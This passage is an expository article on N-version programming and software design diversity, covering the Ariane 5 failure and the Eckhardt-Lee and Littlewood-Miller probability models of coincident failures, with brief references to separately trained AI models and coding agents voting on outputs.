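# Design diversity and N-version programming: do independently written programs, and separately trained AI models, fail independently?

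## Redundancy, software faults and the idea of independently written versions

N-version programming is a method for keeping a computer system working despite faults in its software. Several teams write separate programs for the same task, the system runs all of them on the same inputs, and a vote or comparison selects the output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed it in 1977 and 1978. It is the best-known form of design diversity, which means using differently designed components so that one design fault does not disable them all. Designers have applied the idea to railway signalling, Airbus flight controls and the protection of nuclear reactors (Bishop, *Review of Software Design Diversity*, 1995). The method is worth its cost only if the programs seldom fail on the same input, and much of the research since the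 1970s concerns how often they do. The same condition applies to using separately trained AI models to check one another's outputs.

### Why a spare copy does not help against a design fault

Engineers have long made reliable systems out of less reliable hardware by duplicating it. Solder joints crack and chips burn out, but two units of the same make rarely fail in the same hour, so a spare can usually take over. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) describes a computer with its logic in triplicate, in which voting circuits pass on whatever value at least two of the three copies produce. Lyons and Vanderkulk simulated random component failures in a hypothetical machine with this design and compared its reliability with the predictions of simple formulas.

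Redundancy works here because different units wear out at different times. A design mistake, however, is in every copy from the start, so if the copies face the same conditions, whatever triggers the mistake in one triggers it in all of them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make this point at the start of their survey of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*. Reliability engineers call the failure of several redundant parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

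The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 after the same software fault shut down both of its inertial reference systems, the units that measure its attitude and its movement through space. The two units ran in parallel with identical hardware and software, and the on-board computer was meant to switch to the standby if the active unit failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that, about 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the software in the active unit tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. The number was too large and the code did not guard that conversion, so the processor signalled an error and shut down, as its specification required. The standby could not take over because it had shut down for the same reason one data cycle, or 72 milliseconds, earlier.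 The active unit was by then transmitting a diagnostic bit pattern, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to full deflection, and the rocket broke up.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The oversized number came from a routine that aligns the unit before launch and has no use after lift-off. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight to meet an Ariane 4 requirement for handling interrupted countdowns, which launch crews had needed only once, in 1989. Engineers had looked for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80 per cent, and judged that the other three were physically limited or had a wide margin. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 follows a different early trajectory and builds up horizontal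 speed much faster.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board described the units as "two still healthy critical units of equipment", and blamed the shutdown rule on a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. Stopping a unit and switching to the other one makes sense if an error signal means that a part has worn out, but it doesn't help when both units contain the same mistake.

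Identical copies give some protection against software faults when they do not meet exactly the same conditions. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose machines ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. The second copy survived 82 per cent of the software-caused failures, since many of them arose only in a temporary state of the operating system that did not recur on the other machine. Ariane's two units were measuring the same flight, so they did not have this protection.

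### Faults, failures and the demands that connect them

A fault is a defect introduced when someone writes or changes a program. A failure is a wrong output that a fault causes on a particular occasion. A fault can sit in a program for years without causing a failure. The unguarded conversion, for example, did no harm on Ariane 4.

A demand is one input, or one sequence of inputs, that the program must handle correctly. A fault becomes a failure when a demand triggers it. Littlewood and colleagues use the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which stands idle until the plant drifts into a dangerous state and must then act. Here a single demand is the full sequence of temperatures, pressures and flow rates that the sensors report during one such incident. The demand includes the full sequence because the program stores earlier readings, and its response to the latest one depends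 on them.

Software is deterministic, at least in principle. If a program fails on some demand, it will fail on that demand every time until someone repairs it. It may therefore seem odd to give a program a probability of failure, as one would a light bulb. The uncertainty lies in the demands: nobody knows which one will come next. The demand profile is the list of probabilities with which each possible demand occurs in use. Some demands belong to the program's failure set, meaning the demands that it gets wrong, and the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a demand drawn from the profile falls in that set:

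pfd = the sum of the probabilities of all demands in the failure set.

Suppose a program mishandles three demands, which occur with probabilities of 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002. Its pfd is 0.001, or one failure in a thousand demands. If the operators then run the plant differently and the rarest of the three becomes ten times as common, the pfd rises to 0.0028, although the code hasn't changed. A pfd therefore depends on how a program is used as well as on its code, and a program that is reliable in one place may be dangerous in another. The Ariane software, for example, was moved to a new rocket, and on the first flight it met a demand that the old rocket had never produced.

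Faults differ in size in the same sense. One can think of a fault as the set of demands that a correct repair would remove from the failure set, and demands from some of these sets come up in use far more often than others. Littlewood and colleagues report a study by Adams of problem records from large IBM systems, in which the smallest faults, a third of all those uncovered, each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers tend to find the large faults early, and no realistic amount of testing would remove all the small ones that remain. This is the main reason for wanting a system that tolerates faults.

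In practice, nobody can write down a real program's failure set or its full demand profile, so engineers estimate its pfd by running it on realistic demands and counting the failures.

### How an N-version system runs

The idea of checking a calculation by having it done twice independently is older than electronics. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, recommended using two computers, by which he meant people, for a calculation. We trust a total more when two clerks reach it by their own methods than when one clerk adds the column twice.

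An N-version system begins with one specification, which states what the program must do, the format of its data, and the points at which the programs must submit results for comparison. Separate teams then each write a program, called a version, from that specification. The teams do not talk to one another, but they are linked indirectly, because a team that finds an error in the specification reports it to the managers, who send the correction to every team. Managers may let the teams choose their own methods and rely on the natural variation between people, or they may require the teams to use different programming languages or tools.

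The single specification is a weak point, as Ariane 5 shows. The project partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial units, and the specification also required the units to shut down on any error. A second team working from that document would not have known about the new trajectory either, and would have followed the same shutdown rule. It might have guarded the conversion or stored the number in a wider format, but only through luck or good habits.

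Every version receives the same inputs, usually on its own processor, and a decision routine called the voter collects the outputs. Where correct versions must agree exactly, the voter takes the majority value. Often they need not agree exactly, because two sound methods of calculation can differ in the last decimal places, and the voter may then take the middle value. With three versions and only one at fault, the middle value is always acceptable, because it comes either from a correct version or from a faulty one whose output lies between two correct ones. Butler makes this argument in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (2008) and also warns that the mechanisms for managing redundancy introduce faults of their own. Most of the problems found in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter aircraft, were in the logic that managed its redundant channels.

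If one version of three is wrong, the other two outvote it. Voting can break down in a coincident failure, when two or more versions fail on the same demand. When their wrong outputs differ, the voter finds no majority, but it does detect an error. When two wrong outputs match, the voter chooses the wrong answer and discards the right one. This is the worst case, because comparing the failed versions cannot reveal the error.

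A recovery block also uses several versions, but runs them one at a time. As Torres-Pomales (2000) describes it in *Software Fault Tolerance*, the system saves its state, runs one version and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state and tries another version. The backup can be a simpler program that gives a rougher answer. The drawback is that someone has to write an acceptance test for each application, and the test must recognise a wrong answer with no second answer to compare it with. A voter, by contrast, only compares outputs and can serve almost any program.

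A self-checking pair consists of two units that receive the same inputs and a comparator that silences both if their outputs differ, so that another pair can take over. Butler describes pairs of identical processors, which catch a broken processor but would miss a shared bug. Pairs built from different versions can also catch a bug. Two such pairs, four versions in all, can tolerate the failure of any one version.

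Two configurations recur throughout the literature. A 1-out-of-2 system works if at least one of its two versions works. This suits reactor protection because shutting down the reactor is a safe action. The reactor shuts down if either version signals a shutdown, so the system fails to respond to a dangerous incident only if both versions miss it. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe action, and its controls need a usable output at every moment. A 2-out-of-3 system, which works if at least two of its three versions work, can supply that output by majority vote.

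### The conjecture and the arithmetic behind it

Chen and Avizienis based their proposal on the conjecture that having teams program independently would "greatly reduce the probability of identical software faults" in more than one version. Avizienis later restated this in terms of errors, saying that separate efforts would assure a low probability of similar errors at the same comparison points, and he acknowledged that the method's effectiveness depended on the conjecture being true. He also suggested that combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification and testing might give higher reliability at lower cost.

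Neither wording quantifies the benefit. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that nobody can test a claim of "low probability" until someone says how low. They could, however, test statistical independence. Bishop distinguishes two assumptions. The first, which is fairly modest, is that separate teams will make different mistakes and that this will make coincident failures less likely. The second, which is much stronger, is failure independence, meaning that one version's failure on a random demand leaves the probability of another's failure unchanged. The word "independent" has caused much confusion because it describes both teams that work separately and failures that are statistically unrelated, and the first does not guarantee the second.

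Under failure independence the probability that two versions both fail is the product of their separate probabilities. Let each version have a pfd of p. A 1-out-of-2 system fails only when both versions fail, which has probability p². A 2-out-of-3 system fails when exactly two versions fail or when all three do. There are three ways to choose the two, each with probability p²(1 − p), so

pfd of the 2-out-of-3 system = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

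With p = 0.001 this comes to 0.000002998, or about three failures in a million demands, compared with a thousand for each version alone.

| Failures per million demands, one version | 1-out-of-2 system | 2-out-of-3 system |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 28,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 298 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The 2-out-of-3 system fails about three times as often as the 1-out-of-2 system because it contains three pairs of versions and fails if both versions in any pair fail. Redundancy reduces failures by a larger factor in both systems when the individual versions are more reliable. A vote among three versions cuts failures by a factor of less than four if each version fails one time in ten, but by a factor of over 300 if each fails one time in a thousand. Adding more versions lowers the failure probability further. A majority vote among five versions with a pfd of 0.001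 would fail about once in a hundred million demands.

Every figure in the two right-hand columns comes from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the programs fail independently. If they do, three teams of ordinary competence could produce a system far more reliable than any of them could build alone, and more reliable than testers could usually confirm for a single program. In their 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that the programs they had collected did not fail independently.

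Even a small departure from independence is enough to make the system fail far more often than the formula predicts. Suppose that each of three versions still has a pfd of 0.001, but that one in ten of its failures occurs on demands where all three versions fail together, while the rest occur independently. The shared failures alone make the system fail on 100 demands in a million, and the independent failures add between two and three more. The system fails about 34 times as often as the formula predicts, and about 98 per cent of its failures occur on the demands that all three versions get wrong.

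## Probability theory: why independently written versions fail together

Two teams can work in complete isolation and still write programs that tend to fail on the same demands, because some demands are harder to handle correctly than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this effect mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They proved that even if the teams worked completely independently, their programs would still, on average, fail together more often than if their failures were independent. The only exception is the unlikely case in which every demand is equally hard.

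### Drawing a program at random

The model treats both the demand and the program as random. The demand is drawn at random from the demand profile. The program is random because nobody knows exactly which one a team will write before it starts work, since other people, or the same people in another month, would make different choices and mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee therefore treated each version as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write to the same specification.

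Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, defines this imaginary population as every string of zeros and ones that would fit in the computer's memory. Most of these strings are gibberish that no software project would produce, but a few are programs that a competent team might well write. The specification, the methods and the choice of staff determine how likely each program is to be produced, but not which one will be.

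The difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), is the proportion of programs that would fail on x if a very large number of teams each wrote one from the same specification. Eckhardt and Lee called θ(x) the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it the difficulty function. A given program either always fails on x or never does, so a difficulty of 0.3 means that three in ten of the programs that teams might have written fail on x every time.

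In the model, isolated development means that the draw of one version does not influence the draw of another. By Salako's test, an observer inside one team should not be able to find out, from anything that happens there, whether another team exists. Under this assumption, the probability that two versions both fail on the fixed demand x is θ(x)². For someone who already knows how hard x is, seeing one version fail on it gives no information about the other. Littlewood and colleagues remark that supporters of design diversity might regard this as an ideal no real project could reach.

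### From a fixed demand to a random one

In service, nobody knows in advance which demand will come next, so the relevant probability is an average over the demand profile. Let Q(x) be the probability that the next demand is x. Then

E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x)

is the average difficulty, which is also the chance that a randomly drawn version fails on a randomly drawn demand. The chance that two versions both fail is the average of the squared difficulty:

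P(both fail) = E[θ²] = Σ Q(x) θ(x)².

The average of a square is generally larger than the square of the average. The gap between them is the variance, the usual measure of how widely a quantity spreads around its mean:

Var(θ) = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − 2E[θ]E[θ] + (E[θ])² = E[θ²] − (E[θ])².

Rearranging gives the central result of the model:

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Assuming that the two versions fail independently and multiplying their failure probabilities gives (E[θ])². The true probability that both fail equals this product plus the variance of the difficulty. Since a variance cannot be negative, the product is never too high.

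Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the argument with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Neither coin affects the other. If someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each lands tails with probability 0.5. If the results were independent, both coins would land tails with probability 0.25, but the actual probability is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², which is 0.26. The coins are independent under either condition but slightly dependent when nobody knows which condition applies, because tails on one coin makes the 0.6 condition more likely.

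### A worked example with five demands

Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with only five possible demands on the software and four programs that a team might write. The first program has probability 0.1 and fails on demands 2 and 4. Two others, with a combined probability of 0.6, each fail on demands 3 and 4. The last has probability 0.3 and fails only on demand 5. The difficulty of a demand is the total probability of the programs that fail on it.

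| Demand | Probability in use, Q | Difficulty, θ | Q × θ | Q × θ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

A single version fails with probability 0.0058, and both versions of a 1-out-of-2 system fail with probability 0.0037, so adding the second version prevents only 36 per cent of the failures. If the versions failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0058², or about 0.0000336, which is 110 times lower than 0.0037.

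The same numbers show what an observer learns from a failure. Before anything happens, the chance that the second version will fail on the next demand is 0.0058. If the first version then fails, the demand cannot have been the easy one that makes up 99 per cent of use. It was almost certainly demand 3 or demand 4, and most of the programs that a team might write fail on those. The chance that the second version fails as well is now 0.0037 ÷ 0.0058, or 64 per cent. In general,

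P(second fails, given that the first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ) ÷ E[θ].

Neither program has affected the other. The first failure is evidence that the demand is hard, and both programs must handle the same demand.

### What failure independence would require

The variance is zero only if the difficulty is the same on every demand that can occur, so only then can the versions fail independently on average. Eckhardt and Lee prove that constant difficulty is necessary and sufficient, whatever the number of versions. In the example above, all five demands would need a difficulty of 0.0058, including the routine demand that every program handles correctly. Real software is unlikely to meet this condition, because teams test routine demands the most and the faults that remain are in the unusual cases.

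Anyone who multiplies failure probabilities has therefore assumed, usually without noticing, that difficulty is constant across demands. Eckhardt and Lee also warn that a low failure rate is not a sign of independence. Failures in a population of excellent programs can be very dependent if the few that occur fall on the same few demands. The dependence comes from how unevenly difficulty is spread, which the average doesn't show.

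Demands differ in difficulty for many reasons. Salako mentions problems that are hard to think through, complex algorithms, ambiguous specifications, and debugging that covers too little of the program. Another reason is shared education, since programmers who went to similar schools and used the same reference books may all have the same blind spot. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that the model already covers this case by treating the blind spot as a set of demands with high difficulty, and that the teams can still be perfectly isolated from one another.

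Demands can also differ in difficulty for reasons that have nothing to do with human psychology. Bishop describes one such reason, called error masking. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if any one of several conditions is true, and two versions each contain a different bug in the calculation of one condition. As long as some other condition is true, the alarm sounds anyway and neither bug has any effect. The bugs can show only when all the other conditions are false, which happens in both versions at the same time because they read the same inputs.

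The size of this effect follows from the model. Suppose the bugs are exposed on a fraction s of demands, and each version then gives a wrong output with probability e, independently of the other. The difficulty is e on the exposed demands and zero elsewhere. Each version fails with probability s × e, and both fail together with probability s × e². If the versions failed independently over all demands, both would fail with probability s² × e², so coincident failures are 1/s times as frequent as independence predicts. If the bugs are exposed on one demand in a hundred, the factor is 100, however small e is. Bishop adds that almost any program masks some errors, because most programs reduce many inputs to fewer outputs.

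### Majority votes

For a system that takes a majority vote among N versions, with N odd, Eckhardt and Lee assume a perfect voter and count a failure whenever at least m = (N + 1)/2 versions are wrong. They make no distinction between wrong outputs that match and wrong outputs that differ. Their reasoning is that a system doing something critical, such as controlling an aircraft, has lost that function in either case. On a demand with difficulty θ, the probability that the majority is wrong is

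h(θ; N) = Σ C(N, j) θʲ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to j = N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j versions out of N. The system's average failure probability is then

P(N) = Σ Q(x) h(θ(x); N).

With three versions, h(θ; 3) = 3θ² − 2θ³, the familiar 2-out-of-3 formula with θ in place of the pfd. The correct calculation applies h to the difficulty of each demand and then averages the results, whereas the independence calculation averages the difficulties first and then applies h. If no demand has a difficulty above one half, averaging first can only make the system look better than it is, because h curves upwards over that range.

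To see how much this matters, Eckhardt and Lee made up a distribution of difficulty they considered reasonable. On 98.98 per cent of demands, every program is correct. On the rest, the difficulty runs from 0.01 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01, and each step up is half as common as the one before. The average failure probability of one version is about 0.0002. The two calculations give the following figures for this distribution.

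| Versions | Failures per billion demands, assuming independence | Failures per billion demands, with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203,600 | 203,600 |
| 3 | 124 | 17,500 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 2,290 |
| 9 | under 0.001 | 81 |
| 17 | under 0.001 | 0.4 |

Five versions reduce failures by a factor of about 100, but if they failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. A designer who needs fewer than one failure in a billion demands would conclude from the independence formula that five versions are enough, but 17 are needed when difficulty varies.

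Extra versions help less than expected because voting is less effective on hard demands than on easy ones. Where the difficulty is 0.01, a vote among five versions fails about a thousand times less often than a single version. Where it is 0.10, the vote fails only about 12 times less often. As versions are added, a growing share of the remaining failures therefore comes from the hardest demands. In this distribution, only 63 in every 100,000 demands have a difficulty of 0.05 or more, but they cause 18 per cent of a single version's failures and 58 per cent of a five-version system's.

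Another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples shows that better programs do not remove the problem. All programs are correct on all but one demand in 100,000, and on that demand five per cent of them fail, so a single version fails on average once in two million demands. Meeting a target of one failure in a billion demands takes nine versions, whereas three would be more than enough according to the independence formula. When Eckhardt and Lee made the difficulty vary more, with up to 15 per cent of programs failing on the hardest demands, the average version failed about once in 180,000 demands. The target then required 21 versions, but the independence formula still gave three.

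Eckhardt and Lee invented these distributions, as they say, because almost nobody had measured difficulty at the time. The numbers can't be used as forecasts for any real system, but they show that two populations of programs with similar average reliability can gain very different amounts from voting.

A single correlation coefficient also cannot replace the information that the average leaves out. Eckhardt and Lee criticised an earlier model that used one such coefficient to describe the dependence between versions, and that calculated the probability of larger groups failing together from the probability for pairs. The probability that three versions all fail is E[θ³], which E[θ] and E[θ²] do not determine.

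### The floor, and the best number of versions

So far every additional pair of versions has reduced the failure probability, if only slowly, but this stops being true when some demands have a difficulty above one half. Most of the programs that teams might write are wrong on such a demand, so adding versions to the vote makes a wrong result more likely. With a difficulty of 0.6, one version fails with probability 0.6, a vote among three with probability 0.648, and a vote among five with probability 0.683. As the number of versions grows, the probability approaches 1, for the same reason that a large opinion poll almost always identifies the majority view.

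In the limit of very many versions, the system gets every demand with a difficulty below one half right and every demand above it wrong. Demands at exactly one half go either way. The failure probability therefore approaches

P(θ > ½) + ½ P(θ = ½),

and where voting helps at all, this is the floor that more versions cannot remove. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples the floor is five failures in a million demands. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for repeated votes by one AI model, whose accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is its most common one.

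A mistake in the shared specification can obviously create such demands. How often they arise otherwise has to be measured. Knight and Leveson ran their 27 programs on a million random inputs, and no more than eight programs, well below half, ever failed on the same input. A test of that size would very probably have included majority-defeating demands as frequent as five in a million. It could easily have missed much rarer ones, which would still matter to a designer whose target is one failure in a billion.

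When a demand profile contains both moderately hard and very hard demands, reliability can peak at a certain number of versions. Suppose that ten demands in a million have a difficulty of 0.1, four in a million have a difficulty of 0.6, and no program fails on any of the others. One version fails 3.40 times per million demands on average. A vote among three versions lowers this to 2.87, and a vote among five to 2.82, because voting removes more failures on the moderately hard demands than it adds on the very hard ones. With seven versions the rate rises to 2.87, because few failures on the moderately hard demands are left to remove, while failures on the very hard ones keep increasing. With enough versions the rate approaches 4, which is worse than using a single program. In the example that Eckhardt and Lee computed, reliability peaked at seven versions, and systems with more than seven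 were less reliable but still better than one version.

Majority voting is less reliable than a single version, even with only three versions, if all the failures occur on demands with a difficulty above one half. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of a population in which every program is correct except on a small set of demands with a difficulty of 0.6. They call this highly unlikely, but it shows that a rule for hardware does not always apply to software. When components fail independently, a majority vote is more reliable than one component whenever the failure probability is below one half. In the example, the average failure probability is far below one half, but voting still makes failure more likely.

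They also found a condition that guarantees that voting does no harm. Voting has equal and opposite effects at difficulties equally far above and below one half. For example, a vote among three raises the failure probability from 0.6 to 0.648 and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.352, a change of 0.048 each way. Voting therefore cannot raise the average failure probability if, for every band of difficulty above one half, demands in the band equally far below one half are at least as common. This condition always holds when no demand defeats more than half of the programs. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the profile with difficulties of 0.1 and 0.6 violates it, yet three versions still fail less often than one.

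This problem does not affect a 1-out-of-N system, which fails only if all its versions fail. Its average failure probability is E[θᴺ], and since θ is never greater than 1, each additional version lowers this or leaves it unchanged. As N grows, the average falls toward the probability of a demand that every possible program gets wrong, which is a lower limit than majority voting has. Demands that most versions get wrong are therefore a bigger problem for flight controls, which need a majority, than for reactor protection, which does not.

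### What the averages leave open

Every probability in the model is an average over programs that teams might have written, but an engineer has to judge the particular programs they wrote. In the five-demand example, the average pair fails with probability 0.0037, but no actual pair has that pfd. There is a 42 per cent chance that exactly one of the two teams writes the program that fails only on demand 5, in which case the two programs never fail together. There is a 36 per cent chance that both teams write programs that fail on demands 3 and 4, in which case the second program contributes nothing and the pair has a pfd of 0.0085, worse than that of the average single version.

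Finding one pair of programs that never fail together doesn't refute the theory. Eckhardt and Lee compare that conclusion to calling a coin biased because it landed heads twice in two tosses. The theory also doesn't prove that any particular pair is poor, but it does show that two versions won't necessarily fail independently just because their teams worked separately. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if two versions each have a probability of failure on demand of one in a thousand, nobody can assume one in a million for the pair, so someone has to measure the system's actual probability of failure.

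The difficulty function can rarely be measured for a new project. Estimating θ(x) for even one demand requires many separately written programs, and a project that pays for two or three has far too few. Experiments with many programs can provide estimates. *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions* (Lee and Eckhardt, 1987) used the results from Knight and Leveson's 27 programs to estimate an average failure probability of 0.00070 for one version and 0.000037 for a vote among three, a reduction by a factor of 19. If the versions had failed independently, the probability for the vote would have been about 0.0000015, or 1/25 of the estimate.

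The test had a million inputs, so the statistical error in these estimates was small, about four per cent for the three-version figure. But that precision applies only to the 27 programs tested. Lee and Eckhardt expected considerable variation if the experiment were repeated with other programmers, and they conceded that random drawing may not be the correct model of how programs are produced. Later tests have nevertheless supported the prediction of positive correlation. Knight and Leveson rejected independence for programs written by students, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) rejected it for programs written by AI.

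The assumption that teams work in perfect isolation is also an idealisation, because they all receive the same corrections to the specification and managers may test all versions on the same cases. Salako and Strigini extended the model to cover such common influences. In the extended model, two versions no longer fail independently even on a fixed demand x. The probability that both fail on x is the product of their difficulties plus a covariance, which is positive when the influence tends to make x harder, or easier, for both teams at once.

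Communication that makes the versions dependent can still reduce the chance that they fail together. Suppose that a passage in the specification is unclear, and that each team has a 0.5 chance of misreading it and failing on demand x. If the teams remain isolated, both fail on x with probability 0.25. Now suppose there is an even chance that the manager notices the problem and sends both teams a clarification, which reduces each team's chance of failure to 0.1. Both then fail with probability ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.5², or 0.13. That is more than the 0.09 from squaring the new average difficulty of 0.3, so the versions are dependent, but it is still about half of 0.25. A clarification can also do harm if it spreads one team's mistaken view to the others. Salako and Strigini conclude that strict isolation is not always the best policy, and that managers face a trade-off between making each version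 more reliable and keeping its mistakes separate from those of the others.

The 1985 model also assumes that a given demand is equally difficult for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption by giving each development method its own difficulty function, so a demand that is hard under one method may be easy under another.

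## Probability theory: deliberately different development methods

Forced diversity means requiring the teams to use different programming languages, algorithms, tools or testing methods, instead of only keeping them apart. Littlewood and Miller model what such requirements can achieve, still assuming that the teams are perfectly isolated.

### Two difficulty functions

Let A and B be two development methods, where a method means the whole set of constraints under which a team works. Each method makes some programs more likely and rules others out, so the difficulty of a demand depends on the method. Let θA(x) be the difficulty of demand x under method A, and θB(x) its difficulty under method B. Because the teams are isolated, a version from each method both fail on a fixed demand x with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over the demand profile gives

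P(A and B both fail) = Σ Q(x) θA(x) θB(x) = E[θAθB].

The covariance of two quantities measures whether they tend to be high together:

Cov(θA, θB) = E[(θA − E[θA])(θB − E[θB])] = E[θAθB] − E[θA]E[θB].

Rearranging gives the central formula of the model:

P(A and B both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The product on the right is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. If both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes the variance of a single difficulty function, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the demands that are harder than average under A tend to be easier than average under B. A failure of the first version then makes a failure of the second less likely, so the two fail together less often than independent versions would. If every demand has zero difficulty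 under at least one method, the two versions never fail together, even if both contain faults.

An invented example shows both signs. Suppose half of all demands arise while a plant is starting up and half while it is running steadily, and three methods have the following difficulties.

| Method | Start-up | Steady running | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
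| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

All three methods produce equally reliable versions on average. If versions failed independently, any pair would fail together on 4 demands in 10,000, but the pairs behave very differently.

| Pair | Joint failures per 10,000 demands | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 5 | +0.0001 |
| B and B | 8 | +0.0004 |
| A and B | 6 | +0.0002 |
| A and C | 2 | −0.0002 |
| B and C | 0 | −0.0004 |

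Negative covariance is much harder to achieve when most demands are easy. Suppose that the demands in this example make up only 2 per cent of use, and that every program handles the other 98 per cent correctly. If programs from A and C failed independently, they would now fail together on 0.16 per million demands, but they actually fail together on 4 per million, 25 times as many. The methods' strengths and weaknesses are unchanged, but the covariance has become positive because the routine demands are easy under both. Only programs from B and C, which have no hard demand in common, still fail together less often than independent programs would.

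Littlewood and colleagues expect the difficulty functions of real methods to be positively correlated, and they see no way to justify assuming that they are negatively correlated for a real application. Being able to justify that assumption would be very useful to an engineer, because multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities would then overestimate the chance that both fail together.

### When mixing methods helps

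A short argument shows when two methods are better than one for a 1-out-of-2 system. A square is never negative, so

0 ≤ E[(θA − θB)²] = E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2E[θAθB].

The failure probability of the mixed pair, E[θAθB], is therefore at most the average of the failure probabilities of the two unmixed pairs. Salako uses this to advise a manager who has no reason to prefer either method. If the manager chose one method at random for both teams, the expected failure probability would equal that average, so giving each team a different method is at least as good, provided that it costs no more.

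If the two unmixed pairs are equally good, the mixed pair is at least as good as either. Equally reliable single versions are not enough. Methods A and B in the example produce equally reliable versions, but replacing one of two A versions with a B version would raise joint failures from 5 to 6 per 10,000. Two A versions are better than two B versions because method A spreads its difficulty more evenly.

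Littlewood and Miller also proved a result for larger 1-out-of-n systems. If the methods are equally good and there are fewer methods than versions, the best design uses every method and spreads the versions over them as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, AABBC is better than AAABC. The same kind of inequality explains why. AAABC fails with probability E[θA³θBθC] and ABBBC with probability E[θAθB³θC]. If A and B are interchangeable, these are equal, and each is the same as

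E[θAθBθC × (θA² + θB²)/2].

Since (θA² + θB²)/2 is never less than θAθB, this is at least E[θA²θB²θC], which is the failure probability of AABBC.

### Majority votes and weaker methods

No such rule holds for a majority vote. Littlewood and colleagues report that even when three methods produce equally reliable versions, a 2-out-of-3 system with one version from each method can be less reliable than one with three versions from a single method. The single-method system can in turn be less reliable than three copies of the same program.

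The following invented case has both properties. One demand in a thousand is hard, and the hard demands fall into three equally common types. Each method has a difficulty of zero on one type, different for each method, and 0.9 on the other two. A single version fails on 600 demands per million, and so do three copies of it. Three versions from one method fail on 648, because majority voting raises the chance of failure wherever the difficulty is above one half. One version from each method fails on 810, because every hard demand has a difficulty of 0.9 for two of the three methods.

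A 1-out-of-3 system built from the same three methods would never fail, because for every demand, one of the methods produces versions that handle it correctly. The best choice of methods for a protection system can therefore be the worst for a voting system. But this example depends on very high difficulties. If the difficulty is 0.3 instead of 0.9, a single version fails on 200 demands per million, while a voting system fails on 144 with three versions from one method and on 90 with one version from each. Mixing methods stops helping in this example once the difficulty exceeds 0.75. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for 2-out-of-3 systems whose conditions could be checked in practice.

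Even in a 1-out-of-2 system, a very different method can be a poor choice if it is also weak. Suppose again that start-up and steady running are equally common. A good method has a difficulty of 0.02 at start-up and zero in steady running. A second method has difficulties of 0.03 and 0.20, so most of its failures occur where the first method has none. Two versions by the good method fail together on 2 demands in 10,000, but one version by each method fails on 3. The mixed pair never fails in steady running, because the first method's version always works there, but it fails more often at start-up, where the second method is slightly worse than the first. Salako shows that replacing one of the two versions with one by a method that is no better on any demand can never improve the pair.

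Conversely, two mediocre methods, each with an average difficulty of 0.03, would never fail together if one failed only at start-up and the other only in steady running. That pair would be more reliable than most pairs in the first example, although its individual versions are less reliable. A manager therefore has to weigh the reliability of each version against the difference between them, which requires figures for both.

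### What anyone knows about real methods

Such figures are scarce. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two sets of experimental data. The correlation was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for data from an error-seeding experiment by Knight and Ammann. The second result shows that negative correlation is possible, but Littlewood and colleagues call it rather contrived. Error seeding means planting faults in programs, and these may not follow the same pattern as the mistakes teams make under different methods. The calculation also needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than any real project would have.

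The covariance can also be calculated for two finished programs, where it compares their shared failures with their separate ones:

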